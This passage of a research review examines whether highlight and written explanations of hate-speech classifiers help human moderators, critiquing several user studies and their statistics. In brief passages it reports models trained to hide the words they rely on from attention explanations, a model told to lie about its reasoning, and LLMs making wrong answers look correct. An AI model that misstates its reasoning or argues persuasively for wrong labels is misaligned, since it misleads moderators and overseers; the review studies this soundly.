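| BERT, attention | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.468 → 0.452 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

In the older network, training made the attention highlights much more like the human rationales but no more faithful. The LIME highlights became barely more like the rationales, which suggests that training changed what the classifier displayed more than what it used. In BERT, training made the attention highlights worse on every measure in the table, while the LIME highlights became slightly more faithful and slightly less like the rationales. This could mean that BERT had come to depend on fewer words.

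Muscato and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared a method that directly matches attention to rationales with one that first trains the classifier to fill in hidden parts of the rationales. With majority-vote rationales in English, direct matching gave much higher token F1 (0.651 against 0.504) but did worse on three of the four faithfulness scores. In Portuguese, it did better on all four. They did not include a version trained without rationales, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether either method improved on ordinary training.

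The same gap weakens *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which trained RoBERTa on HateXplain and found that matching attention to human rationales raised the classification score (macro F1) from 0.82 to 0.84. After this training, the attention highlights overlapped with the human rationales at a token F1 of 0.60, and deleting the highlighted words lowered the predicted probability by 0.60. Integrated Gradients had lower overlap (0.44) but a larger drop (0.74), so the highlights closer to the human rationales were again less faithful to the classifier. The paper concludes that the training improves how well explanations are grounded, but it gives no explanation scores for the classifier trained without rationales. It also reports overlap with human rationales for a second dataset, although it says that dataset has no human rationales.

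A better argument for rationale training is that it may reduce false positives. In the 2026 paper, the false positive rate on posts that mention an identity group fell from 33.4% to 26.9%. It fell from 44.1% to 32.4% for posts about Muslims but rose slightly for posts about Africans. Mathew and colleagues also report less bias on all their measures, but in their own results the older network became worse at telling harmless posts that mention a group from toxic posts that do not.

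Training can also hide which words a classifier uses. In 2020 Pruthi and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to give certain words little attention while still using them to make predictions. This is possible because a network mixes information between words as it processes a sentence, so a model that attends to "couple" may be using information that came from "gay".

Wang and colleagues found signs of this in hate speech classifiers that they had trained to give less weight to identity words. The training reduced some kinds of bias, but attention highlights became much worse at revealing the biased predictions that remained, especially when the training had targeted attention. Occlusion and several gradient methods still worked. Auditors should therefore not rely on the kind of highlight that a classifier was trained to produce.

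### Ratings by human readers

None of these tests measures what readers do, such as whether a moderator who saw the highlight would uphold the flag. The 2026 paper on rationale training reports that it did not test its explanations on people. Two of the other papers collected ratings, but neither measured whether an explanation changed anyone's decision about a post.

Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate highlights on 40 HateXplain posts and found little agreement among them. When asked whether the highlighted words made sense for a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, they gave ratings from 1 to 4 out of 5. They also rated faithfulness, which is whether the highlights show what the classifier used, but they had no way to observe this.

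Wang and colleagues' study is closer to the moderator's problem. Participants saw highlights for 48 comments and rated how far each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. When the highlights came from an occlusion method that ignored the direction of each word's effect, the ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured bias. Participants found highlights from a gradient method easiest to interpret, rating them 3.2 out of 5, but the correlation with those was only 0.12. The study was small, and it didn't test whether participants could catch wrong labels, because the classifier had labelled all 48 comments correctly.

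## Experiments with highlighted words

To test whether highlights help people catch wrong predictions, researchers have to show people many wrong predictions. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) chose comments that their classifier often got wrong, so that highlights could not raise people's accuracy merely by making them defer to the classifier.

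### Highlights beside an unreliable prediction

The comments came from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. In August 2018, 108 crowdworkers rated 96 of them, with 54 people rating each comment. Another 480 crowdworkers then read 48 comments each and guessed what share of each comment's raters had called it toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned $1.25 plus five cents for every correct guess. Random guesses would be right a quarter of the time.

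Moderators normally apply a site's rules rather than guess other people's opinions. But the guessing task has a definite right answer even where people's own opinions differ. Having four options instead of two also made it harder, which left more room for highlights to help.

The classifier was a pair of recurrent neural networks (an older design that reads a text word by word). One selected the words to highlight, and the other predicted toxicity from those words alone. On ordinary comments, the classifier picked the right quarter 86% of the time. Carton and colleagues chose a sample of comments that it had classified correctly half the time, according to older ratings. Against the new ratings, it was right on only 36 of the 96 comments (37.5%). The instructions warned participants that the classifier was "not entirely reliable".

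Each condition had 80 participants. Full highlights marked everything the classifier had selected, and partial highlights marked only the most toxic passage. Keyword highlights came from a separate, simpler classifier and marked certain words as toxic wherever they appeared.

| What participants saw with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | False negative rate | False positive rate | Seconds per comment |
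|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |
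| (Classifier on its own) | 0.375 | | 0.396 | 0.229 | |

The two error rates appear to count only whether a guess fell on the right side of one half.

Seeing the classifier's prediction raised people's agreement with it from 0.432 to 0.535. They did better on comments the classifier got right and worse on comments it got wrong. Their overall accuracy fell from 0.544 to 0.525, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had little to gain from following the classifier because they were already much more accurate than it was.

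Adding full highlights of the words the classifier had used barely changed people's accuracy (from 0.525 to 0.524) or their agreement with the classifier (from 0.535 to 0.533). The highlights did not make people noticeably better at rejecting the classifier's mistakes, and the overreliance in this experiment came from showing the prediction, with or without highlights.

Carton and colleagues recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points in accuracy. That implies a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points either way, so highlights could have helped or hurt by two or three points without the study detecting it. On a platform that handles thousands of flags a day, a difference that size would affect many posts. Participants may also have been warier than usual, because the researchers had warned them about the classifier and its predictions often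 disagreed with their own judgment. Still, the study would probably have detected a large benefit.

The highlights did save time. Seeing a prediction alone slowed people from 10.16 to 11.87 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding highlights cut the time to 9.95 seconds, and the saving held when the researchers removed the 22 least accurate participants. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), some explanations also made professional moderators faster, by 1.34 seconds per post. Carton and colleagues suggest that it may be better to leave explanations out when time isn't short, because disagreeing with an unexplained prediction forces people to think. Their concern is reasonable, but in their own data the slower group was no more accurate.

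### What people make of missing highlights

Highlights had their clearest effect when people saw them without a prediction. These people missed 35.3% of toxic comments, compared with 27.6% for people who saw only the comment. They also wrongly labeled fewer harmless comments as toxic (13.3% compared with 17.9%). Both differences were statistically significant.

The likely reason is that this classifier highlights only text it classifies as toxic, so it tends to highlight nothing in a comment with a low score. When the prediction is "toxic", people can inspect the highlighted words and reject them as evidence, for example by deciding that "idiots" is fairly mild in context. They usually have no such evidence to dispute when the prediction is "not toxic". Carton and colleagues found that highlights tended to lower people's agreement with "toxic" predictions and raise their agreement with "not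 toxic" ones.

A classifier could easily miss an invented comment such as "This street was lovely until those people moved in", because it contains no rude word. A moderator reading it without highlights might have stopped at "those people". A moderator who has learned that red marks the nasty parts could take the lack of red as a sign that someone has already checked the comment. Tests by Hartmann and colleagues showed that classifiers miss much of this kind of hate, and highlights that mark only toxic words would probably leave many such texts unmarked.

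Carton and colleagues add that people may focus on the highlighted text and neglect the rest, which would cause mistakes even in comments with some highlighting. The results for partial highlights, which marked the least text, fit this idea. People who saw them had the highest false negative rate in the study (0.357) and the lowest false positive rate (0.116), but the differences from full highlights were too small to rule out chance.

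The evidence is also weaker for people who saw a prediction, as moderators usually do. For them, adding full highlights again raised the false negative rate and lowered the false positive rate, but by much less, from 0.315 to 0.337 and from 0.160 to 0.139 respectively. Neither change was significant. The prediction alone had already shifted both rates in those directions, which may have left less room for the highlights to change them.

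Whether the shift is harmful depends on how common toxic comments are. About half of the comments in the experiment were toxic by the older ratings, compared with roughly 10% in the full Wikipedia collection. If the error rates for highlights alone held for 1,000 ordinary comments, 100 of them toxic, people would miss about 8 more toxic comments but wrongly label about 41 fewer harmless ones as toxic. Their total mistakes would fall from about 189 to 155. In a sample with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the same rates would increase total mistakes. The rates would surely change on easier comments, so these totals are only illustrative. Site operators might welcome the shift if they mainly worry about censoring people, but they should not if they mainly worry about letting abuse through.

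Moderators who review only flagged posts will rarely see one with no highlighted words. The problem is more likely when they also check posts that score just below the threshold, or when the software highlights one insult in a post but misses a worse sentence further down.

### Highlights and edited tweets for posts already flagged

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, looked at the more usual situation in which every post has a flag. They recruited 283 people living in the United States, about half of them Asian, through Prolific, another crowdworking site. Each participant judged 12 tweets that a classifier built on RoBERTa had flagged as anti-Asian hate related to COVID-19, six correctly and six wrongly. Participants knew that the classifier had flagged every tweet, but they weren't told how often it was wrong.

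About a third of the participants saw LIME highlights, a third saw no explanation, and a third saw a counterfactual, which is a version of the post with a small edit that reverses the prediction. For the parking post, a counterfactual might be "The young couple next door are idiots about parking", shown with a note that the classifier would not flag this version. In one of the study's examples, the counterfactual changed "chinese virus" in a tweet to "corona virus".

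Counterfactuals have an advantage over highlights because anyone with access to the classifier can check them. Nguyen and colleagues ran each edited tweet through the classifier to confirm that the prediction changed. Each counterfactual is therefore a true but narrow statement about the classifier, and in the parking example it would reveal the mistake. However, the researchers had to write the edits themselves, because an automatic tool produced versions that distorted the tweets or made no sense, and ChatGPT's versions strayed too far from the originals. The results therefore apply to better counterfactuals than software could produce at the time.

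Participants who saw highlights judged 47.6% of the tweets correctly, against 46.5% of those who saw counterfactuals. Nguyen and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.34. An effect size of this kind (Cohen's d) is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and the reported one does not fit the averages:

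- The averages are 0.4759 and 0.4651, which differ by 0.0108.
- The spreads (standard deviations) are 0.1036 and 0.1088, or about 0.106 combined.
- Dividing 0.0108 by 0.106 gives an effect size of about 0.10.

With about 95 people in each group, an effect of 0.10, or an eighth of a tweet per person, would be far from statistically significant. An effect of 0.34 would require a difference of about 3.6 percentage points. The paper's other effect sizes match their averages and spreads, and the reported significance test is consistent with 0.34, so the most likely explanation is a misprint in one of the two averages. Until someone corrects it, the finding that highlights led to higher accuracy than counterfactuals deserves little weight.

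The comparison between highlights and no explanation is more important, but the paper shows accuracy without an explanation only in an appendix chart and gives no figure for it in the text or tables. Nguyen and colleagues write that they report only significant differences, and none of these involves accuracy without an explanation, so presumably neither highlights nor counterfactuals changed accuracy much. The paper's summary that highlights "generally perform better" compares them with counterfactuals, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that highlights help people judge posts.

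The accuracy figures are also strangely low. With six correct flags and six incorrect ones, a person would score 50% by upholding every flag, or on average by tossing a coin. A score of 47.6% means that people upheld the incorrect flags about five percentage points more often than the correct ones.

Highlights probably did not cause this, since people with counterfactuals scored no better. The choice of tweets is a more likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues picked the flagged tweets on which the classifier was least confident, and people may disagree about those tweets too. The answers counted as correct came from two undergraduates who had labelled the tweets for an earlier dataset. That dataset includes only tweets they agreed on, but two people can agree on a borderline case that most others would see differently. Some of the "mistakes" in the experiment may therefore be reasonable disagreements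 with the students.

Separate figures for how often people upheld the right flags and the wrong flags would help, because someone who upholds 70% of the right flags and 75% of the wrong ones gets the same score, 47.5%, as someone who upholds 20% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues had the data for this but did not report it, because their main interest was whether explanations affect some groups of people worse than others.

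Highlights may also make hate speech less upsetting to read. Before and after the task, participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, from 1 to 5. The total rose by an average of 3.4 points for people without an explanation and 1.7 points for people with highlights. For people with counterfactuals, it rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and 1.7 among the others. This is moderate evidence at best, since the study compared five outcomes across three conditions and several subgroups and reports no correction for multiple comparisons. But moderators spend their days reading such material, so an easy way to make it less upsetting would be valuable.

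Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people find highlights a relief because they can look at the few worst words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, the relief comes from the same habit that Carton and colleagues blame for missed toxic comments. Neither study tracked what people read, so this connection is a plausible guess.

Participants who saw counterfactuals agreed slightly more with stereotyped statements about China and South Korea than participants who saw no explanation. The researchers point out that the edited tweet in a counterfactual could still be hateful even though the classifier no longer flagged it. In one case, the edit removed only a hashtag and left the insult in place. Participants may have wrongly trusted the classifier's prediction for the edited tweet, which was part of the explanation, and concluded that the remaining text was acceptable.

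### Highlights labelled with the writer's intent

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, found a much larger benefit with a different kind of highlight. Their software highlights passages and labels each by intent, such as a threat, a demeaning statement or a hostile comparison. It also highlights mentions of social groups. The researchers used GPT-4o (2024) to label a large set of posts, then trained a smaller model on those posts to apply the labels.

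The study recruited 100 people through Clickworker, another crowdwork site, although the paper's ethics statement describes the participants as professional moderators trained to handle hate speech. Each participant judged about 63 posts from a dataset that includes both open and implicit hate. The study compared seven displays, including three controls that highlighted random words or showed a random number in place of the classifier's probability.

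| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 | |
| Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 (helpfulness) |
| Random words, as control for intent | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 (helpfulness) |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 (helpfulness) |
| Random words, as control for group | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 (helpfulness) |
| Classifier's probability | 71% | 31.8 | 3.08 (perceived certainty) |
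| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 | 3.12 (perceived certainty) |

With intent highlights, people were right 12 percentage points more often than with no highlights. They also beat the classifier, which was right on 70% of the posts, by nine percentage points (the paper gives the relative figure, 12.9%). Carton and colleagues had set the standard that a useful explanation should help people do better than both unaided people and the classifier. Nothing in their own study met it.

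The random highlights controlled for the possibility that any coloured words might make people pay more attention. People who saw them were about as accurate as people who saw no highlights, and took over ten seconds longer per post. The benefit of intent highlights must therefore come from which words they mark and how they label them. Accuracy with group highlights was four points higher than with their own random control but only one point higher than with no highlights, so marking who a post is about seems to do little by itself.

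Random highlights are a poor test of misplaced trust, however, because they are obviously bad as well as unfaithful, and people rated them accordingly. A highlight on "door" in the parking post would fool nobody. A highlight on "idiots" is more worrying because it looks sensible even if the word had little to do with why the classifier flagged the post. People's ability to ignore random highlights is no evidence that they can resist plausible but unfaithful ones.

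Random probabilities were more convincing than random highlights. People rated the classifier as about equally certain whether they saw its real probability or a made-up one (3.08 and 3.12). Readers can check a highlighted word against the rest of the sentence, but they can't check "87% likely to be hate speech" that way. The made-up probabilities did little harm here, since accuracy with them was 67%, the same as with no highlights. But Carvallo and colleagues don't report how often people followed a probability that favored the wrong answer.

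There are three reasons to be careful with the 79%. The most basic is that the labels describe the post and do not explain the prediction. The classifier takes the labelled text as input, but the method doesn't show which labels changed its verdict. All the intents on the list are kinds of hate, so labelling a passage as a threat more or less amounts to calling the post hateful. Participants may have done better because they were told the answer. They probably also used their own judgment, since the classifier had the same labels and scored only 70%. One could easily check by calculating how accurate a person would be if they called every post with an intent label hateful and every other post harmless, but the paper doesn't give this figure.

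The posts were also unusually clear. Five senior moderators selected them, and the study kept only those on which at least four agreed. Labels probably work best on such posts, because they can state a meaning that most moderators agree on. In real moderation, people are needed most for the posts on which experienced moderators disagree. The moderators also chose from posts that already had labels, which may have favoured posts whose labels made sense.

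Finally, Carvallo and colleagues used the same annotation guidelines to instruct the participants and to write the prompts for GPT-4o, so a label showed people how the guidelines applied to the post in front of them. Such labels could be very useful to a platform with its own written rules, since new moderators have to learn to apply those rules. But people might not get the same benefit from highlights that only show what a classifier responded to.

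Intent highlights made people about six seconds slower than no highlights did, which seems to contradict Carton and colleagues. But the time per post may include rating how helpful the highlights were, which the moderation tool also asked participants to do. Reading the labels also takes time that plain red highlighting doesn't add.

### Why the results differ

Carton and colleagues suggest a reason for their disappointing result that also fits the later one. People can already spot the rude words in a comment, but they find it hard to predict how others will take those words, and highlighting doesn't help with that. An intent label does help, because it offers an interpretation of the passage. In Guo and colleagues' terms, an explanation can only help by getting people to notice something they would otherwise have missed. Highlighting a word like "idiots" rarely does this, because most readers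 have already noticed it.

But the studies differ in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis. Carton and colleagues chose comments on which their classifier often failed, Nguyen and colleagues chose tweets on which theirs was unsure, and Carvallo and colleagues chose posts on which experts agreed. Explanations may just work better on clear cases. To separate the two possibilities, a study would have to compare plain and labelled highlights of the same words in the same posts.

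The studies also measured different things. Only Carton and colleagues report agreement with the classifier. Half of the flags in Nguyen and colleagues' study were wrong, which was ideal for measuring overreliance, but they report only overall accuracy. Carvallo and colleagues seem to have shown the highlights without any prediction, so their participants had no explicit verdict to accept or reject. Their study is good evidence that labels can help people judge posts, but it can't show whether convincing highlights lead people to accept wrong flags.

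Newer experiments with language models partly support the result on agreement. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged, with GPT-4's help, tutors' replies to students. Written reasons made them accept more of the model's mistakes, but highlights did not. Highlights may be less persuasive than sentences, which would make them both safer and less useful.

### Whether people notice that a highlight is unfaithful

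None of the three experiments on hate speech and toxicity varied how faithful the highlights were while keeping them equally convincing. Carton and colleagues' study came close unintentionally, because a different classifier produced its keyword highlights, so they had no necessary connection to the prediction beside them. People who saw these highlights had an accuracy of 0.518 and an agreement of 0.531, almost the same as people who saw the words the classifier had used (0.524 and 0.533). Taken at face value, this means people did not care, or could not tell, whether a highlight belonged to the prediction.

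This is a weak test, though, because the classifier rated about half of the comments as not toxic, and no version highlighted much in those. In the rest, both versions would often have marked the same insults. The researchers conclude that a simple list of toxic words can work as well as a sophisticated method. That is also a concern, because a platform could present a generic word list as the explanation for any classifier, and its moderators might behave just as they would with the real explanation.

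In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) also compared highlights that differed in faithfulness. They trained BERT to recognise counter-speech in YouTube comments and made highlights with LIME, Integrated Gradients (a gradient method) and GlobEnc (a method based partly on attention). LIME did best in deletion tests. Removing the words that the other two methods ranked highest sometimes raised the probability of the prediction. Participants tried to guess what the classifier had predicted. Their accuracy was at least 12.9% higher with any of the highlights than without, and Integrated Gradients helped slightly more than LIME.

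So the more faithful method was no more useful for guessing the prediction. One reason may be the display, which coloured words green if they counted towards a category and violet if they counted against it. People could guess the prediction from the balance of colours even if the wrong words were coloured. Participants were also less confident with highlights. Their confidence averaged 3.6 out of 5 without any and 2.7 with Integrated Gradients, the method that helped them most. But the study used only five sentences for this task, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, so it can't show how people would respond to highlights that support a wrong prediction.

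Other recent designs vary the kind of help people get but not its faithfulness. For an experiment on toxic conversations, *ComplLLM* (2026) compares a toxic-or-not label alone, short hints with explanations, a list of features, and no help. Such a design can show which display is most useful, but not whether people would notice if the hints had nothing to do with the label.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) did vary faithfulness, though for language model responses rather than hate speech. Some of its explanations came from a model instructed to lie about its reasoning, and people trusted responses less when they came with these false explanations. This is less reassuring than it seems, because readers could see only the text and not the model's reasoning, so the false explanations probably just read worse than the others. The paper also acknowledges that it assumed, without checking,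 that the ordinary explanations were honest.

In any experiment of this kind, readers can't tell a faithful highlight from an unfaithful one if both look equally good on the same post, so they should treat them alike. Faithfulness can matter only when the two look different. A direct test would therefore take a set of wrong flags like the one on the parking post, show some moderators the word that caused the flag ("gay") and others the word that merely looks responsible ("idiots"), and count how many in each group uphold the flag.

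## Experiments with written explanations of hate speech

A written explanation can point out context that highlighted words can't, but it can also make a wrong reading of a post sound sensible. Two experiments from 2023 tested both possibilities on hateful and toxic posts, one with OpenAI's GPT-3 and the other with GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, and there seems to be no published direct replication with a newer model.

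### Arguments for and against the same tweet

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, used 100 tweets from HateXplain. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested whether highlights reveal bias.) HateXplain's three annotators had all labelled 25 of the tweets hateful and 25 normal, and had split two to one on the other 50. The researchers told GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not. Every tweet therefore had one explanation for the label most annotators had chosen and one for the opposite label.

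GPT-3 wrote two versions of each explanation, a short one and a step-by-step one that analyzed the tweet before giving the verdict. The researchers first gave it four sample answers, which they had chosen partly because they were persuasive.

The researchers recruited 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States to rate how hateful the tweets were, from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Three people rated each of the 100 tweets in each of the eight displays, which makes 2,400 ratings, so each person seems to have judged a single tweet. In the table, a "right" explanation supports the label that most HateXplain annotators chose, and the gap is how much higher people rated the hateful tweets than the others.

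| What people saw with the tweet | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Short explanation, right | 2.73 | 3.94 | 1.21 |
| Short explanation, wrong | 3.64 | 3.57 | −0.07 |
| Step-by-step explanation, right | 2.69 | 4.39 | 1.70 |
| Step-by-step explanation, wrong | 3.25 | 3.81 | 0.56 |
| Short explanations for both labels | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
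| Step-by-step explanations for both labels | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |
| Background information only | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.23 |

The short wrong explanations raised the average hatefulness rating of non-hateful tweets from 3.16 to 3.64 and lowered that of hateful tweets from 3.96 to 3.57. Both changes were statistically significant. So people who read these explanations rated the non-hateful tweets as slightly more hateful than the hateful ones. If GPT-3 had picked which label to explain, it would have needed to be right about 68% of the time before its short explanations widened the gap between the ratings of hateful and non-hateful tweets.

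The step-by-step explanations look much better. Wrong ones moved the averages by only 0.09 and 0.15, neither of which was significant, while correct ones moved them by 0.47 and 0.43.

This difference matters most for moderators who see only flagged posts, because every explanation they read supports the label "hateful". When every tweet had a short explanation for that label, the gap shrank from 0.80 to 0.30 (3.94 against 3.64), but with step-by-step explanations it grew to 1.14 (4.39 against 3.25). This is the most encouraging result in the study, but I would not build a moderation tool on it alone, because Wang and colleagues do not test the two versions against each other and report no correction for their many comparisons.

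### Why people resisted some wrong explanations

One of the tweets tells the reader to "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the author's own posts. The short explanation for the label "hateful" is that the author downplays Nazi ideology. The step-by-step version reaches the same conclusion after stating that the author wants Nazis banned. A reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, which is the kind of check Fok and Weld want explanations to allow.

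People's ratings don't support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the step-by-step explanations failed on hateful tweets because people found them convoluted and unsound. On those tweets, people rated the wrong step-by-step explanations as sounder than the wrong short ones (2.88 against 2.35 out of 5), even though the short ones changed their judgements more. On non-hateful tweets, they rated the wrong explanations about equally sound in both versions (3.47 for step-by-step and 3.49 for short).

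They also suggest that short explanations for "hateful" had no effect on hateful tweets because people already considered those tweets hateful. That can't be the whole reason either, since the step-by-step explanations raised the same average to 4.39.

The ratings do show that asking people whether an explanation persuades them is a poor way to find out whether it does. Short arguments that a hateful tweet was harmless scored only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet they lowered the tweets' average hatefulness rating by 0.39. Short arguments that a tweet was hateful scored 3.60 for persuasiveness when they were right and 3.37 when they were wrong, so a moderator would have had little chance of spotting a wrong flag by how convincing its explanation seemed.

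### What GPT-3 was explaining

In this experiment, GPT-3 did not classify the tweets itself but wrote explanations supporting whichever labels the researchers assigned, so half of its explanations were wrong by design. Because no classifier made a decision, the explanations can't be judged as faithful or unfaithful to one. The results show that fluent arguments for a wrong label can change people's judgements, but not how often a working system would produce such arguments.

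A system that picks its own label might do less harm, because it would usually avoid obviously wrong labels. But its mistakes would be on posts that are easy to misread, where a wrong explanation may be most convincing. In other research, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that language models told to explain an incorrect answer made it look correct to both people and other language models.

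The experiment also had no group that saw a verdict without an explanation. A typical explanation contained the words "This tweet is hateful because", so people may have responded to the verdict as well as to the reason. Carton and colleagues had found that a prediction alone raised people's agreement with a classifier. But the step-by-step explanations also contained verdicts, and the wrong explanations of this kind barely changed the averages, so the verdict probably didn't cause the whole effect.

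### Both sides and background information

Some people saw the arguments for "hateful" and "not hateful" side by side. With the short pair, the averages (3.14 and 3.97) were nearly the same as without an explanation (3.16 and 3.96). Wang and colleagues therefore recommend showing both sides. Later researchers have developed the idea, including in a 450-person experiment in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026).

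The short pair removed both the harm and the benefit of a one-sided explanation. After reading 75 words on average, people separated hateful from non-hateful tweets about as well as people who had read nothing extra. The step-by-step pair did a little better, with a gap of 0.98, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it did not scroll to the end before giving their rating.

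In the last version, the researchers asked GPT-3 only for the context of the tweet, without mentioning hate. People disliked the results, which often just summarised the tweet. On hateful tweets, they rated the explanations 1.86 out of 5 for persuasiveness, the lowest score in the study. Yet the gap was 1.23, larger than with either pair. The main change was in non-hateful tweets, which people judged less harshly, at 2.82 on average. (The paper reports this as a fall of 0.24, but its averages differ by 0.34.) Perhaps a dull summary made people reread the tweet, or perhaps the background GPT-3 chose hinted at how it would classify the tweet. The result deserves a follow-up because the background information averaged 28 words, much shorter than a debate.

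### How many labels the explanations changed

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted ratings of 1 or 2 as "not hateful" and 4 or 5 as "hateful", and labeled each tweet by the majority of its three raters. A tweet counted as misclassified if this label differed from the one that three other people had given it without an explanation.

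The trouble is that two groups of three people will often disagree even if neither sees an explanation. Suppose a share *p* of all possible raters would call a tweet hateful. The chance that at least two of three raters do so is

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

and the chance that two separate groups of three reach different labels is 2q(1 − q).

| Split of opinion on the tweet | Chance that two groups of three give different labels |
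|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% |
| 67 to 33 | 38% |
| 80 to 20 | 19% |
| 90 to 10 | 5% |

HateXplain's annotators had split two to one on half of the tweets. If opinion was really split 67 to 33 on those tweets and 90 to 10 on the rest, about 22 of the 100 labels would change without any explanation. These splits are only illustrative, since the true ones are unknown, but ordinary disagreement could account for the whole 20%.

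Research on repeated labelling supports this concern. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), people who labelled the same posts for hate speech twice gave the same answer only 74.5% of the time. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers judged whether 50 posts were offensive, then judged them again two weeks later, and gave the same answer 74.4% of the time.

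At that rate, even three like-minded people who rated the same tweets twice would change their majority label about 11% of the time. Wang and colleagues used different people each time, which adds more disagreement. In *Consistency is Key*, pairs of people agreed on 68.3% of the posts on average. If every post were equally divisive, people would split about 80 to 20 on each one, and two groups of three would give different labels to about 18% of the posts. *Consistency is Key* used posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the figure would be lower for an ordinary sample, but half of Wang and colleagues' tweets were of that kind too.

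Their results show another sign of this problem. Short explanations for both labels left the averages unchanged, but the researchers still counted a significant number of misclassified tweets in that group. With background information, many hateful tweets changed to "not hateful" even though the average for hateful tweets rose slightly. Disagreement between raters would produce this pattern. Explanations may also have raised some people's ratings and lowered others', but there is no way to tell the two apart from the data.

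It is doubtful that these changes are misclassifications. People who saw no explanation gave the tweets labeled non-hateful in HateXplain an average rating of 3.16, slightly on the hateful side of the scale, so their majority labels must sometimes have differed from HateXplain's. If an explanation then led a new group to choose the HateXplain label, the study would count the change as an error.

The count for step-by-step pairs was lower after the researchers excluded the 69 people who hadn't scrolled, but this result has a similar weakness. Excluding them left at least 23 tweets with fewer than three raters, and when a tweet's only two raters disagree, there is no majority to compare with the original. People who scroll to the end may also be more careful in general.

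This doesn't undermine the changes in average ratings, because random disagreement pushes ratings in both directions, while the short explanations pushed them towards the label that GPT-3's text supported. But the 20% is not a reliable estimate of how many decisions explanations make wrong. Having another 300 people rate the tweets without explanations would have provided the missing comparison.

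### Expert and machine explanations of subtle posts

*BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a real moderation system, because the language model, GPT-3.5, classified each post as offensive or not itself. It then named the group the post targeted and wrote one sentence on what the post implied. Participants saw the group and the sentence but not the classification. In one post, the writer asks for "one of the boys" to carry something because it is too heavy for the person addressed. In the paper's example explanation, the target is women and the implication is that they are physically weak. For harmless posts, the explanation gives no target and describes why the post might only look toxic, for example because it swears without expressing prejudice.

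The researchers chose 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic, often because of swearing. To find the 20 hard ones, they started with posts that a classifier had got wrong, then kept those whose correct label they agreed on.

The researchers trained 454 crowdworkers on the task and assigned each to one of four groups. Everyone judged all 30 posts. They could allow a post, treat it leniently (if it was angry or profane but not prejudiced), moderate it (for prejudice and stereotypes) or block it (for hate speech and calls for violence), so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

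| What participants saw with the post | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Expert's explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

The expert explanations, written by two of the researchers, raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on harmless posts that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts but lowered it by 2.1 on the harmless ones, leaving overall accuracy the same as with no explanation.

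Each group had about 113 people, who made roughly 1,100 judgements on each kind of post. Even if all those judgements were independent, chance could easily shift the difference between two groups by four points. The experts' gains are larger than that, but the machine's gain is only 2.4 points.

All three kinds of help slowed people down, from a median of 10.6 seconds per post to about 15. Naming only the targeted group, in a word or two, slowed them nearly as much as a full-sentence explanation. Of the people who saw only the group, 56% called the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw a full explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were working out for themselves how the post related to the group. People who saw only the group were still no more accurate than with the post alone.

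### Whether the experts gave away the answer

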